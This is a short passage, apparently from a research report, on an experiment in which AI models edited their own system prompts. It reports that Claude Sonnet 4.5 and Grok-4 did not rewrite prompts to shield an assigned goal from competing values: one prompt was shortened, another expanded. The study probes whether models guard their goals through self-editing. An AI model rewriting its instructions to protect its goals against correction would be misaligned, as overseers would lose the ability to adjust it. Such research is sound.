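The models also did not edit their prompts to protect an assigned goal from competing ones. Some shortened their prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut one from 269 words to eight, but the result still named several values: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." In improvement mode, Grok-4 kept adding aims such as sustainability, privacy and mental health, until one prompt had grown from 78 words to 212. Its instructions named no goal that an extra value would hinder, so it had little reason to leave any out.
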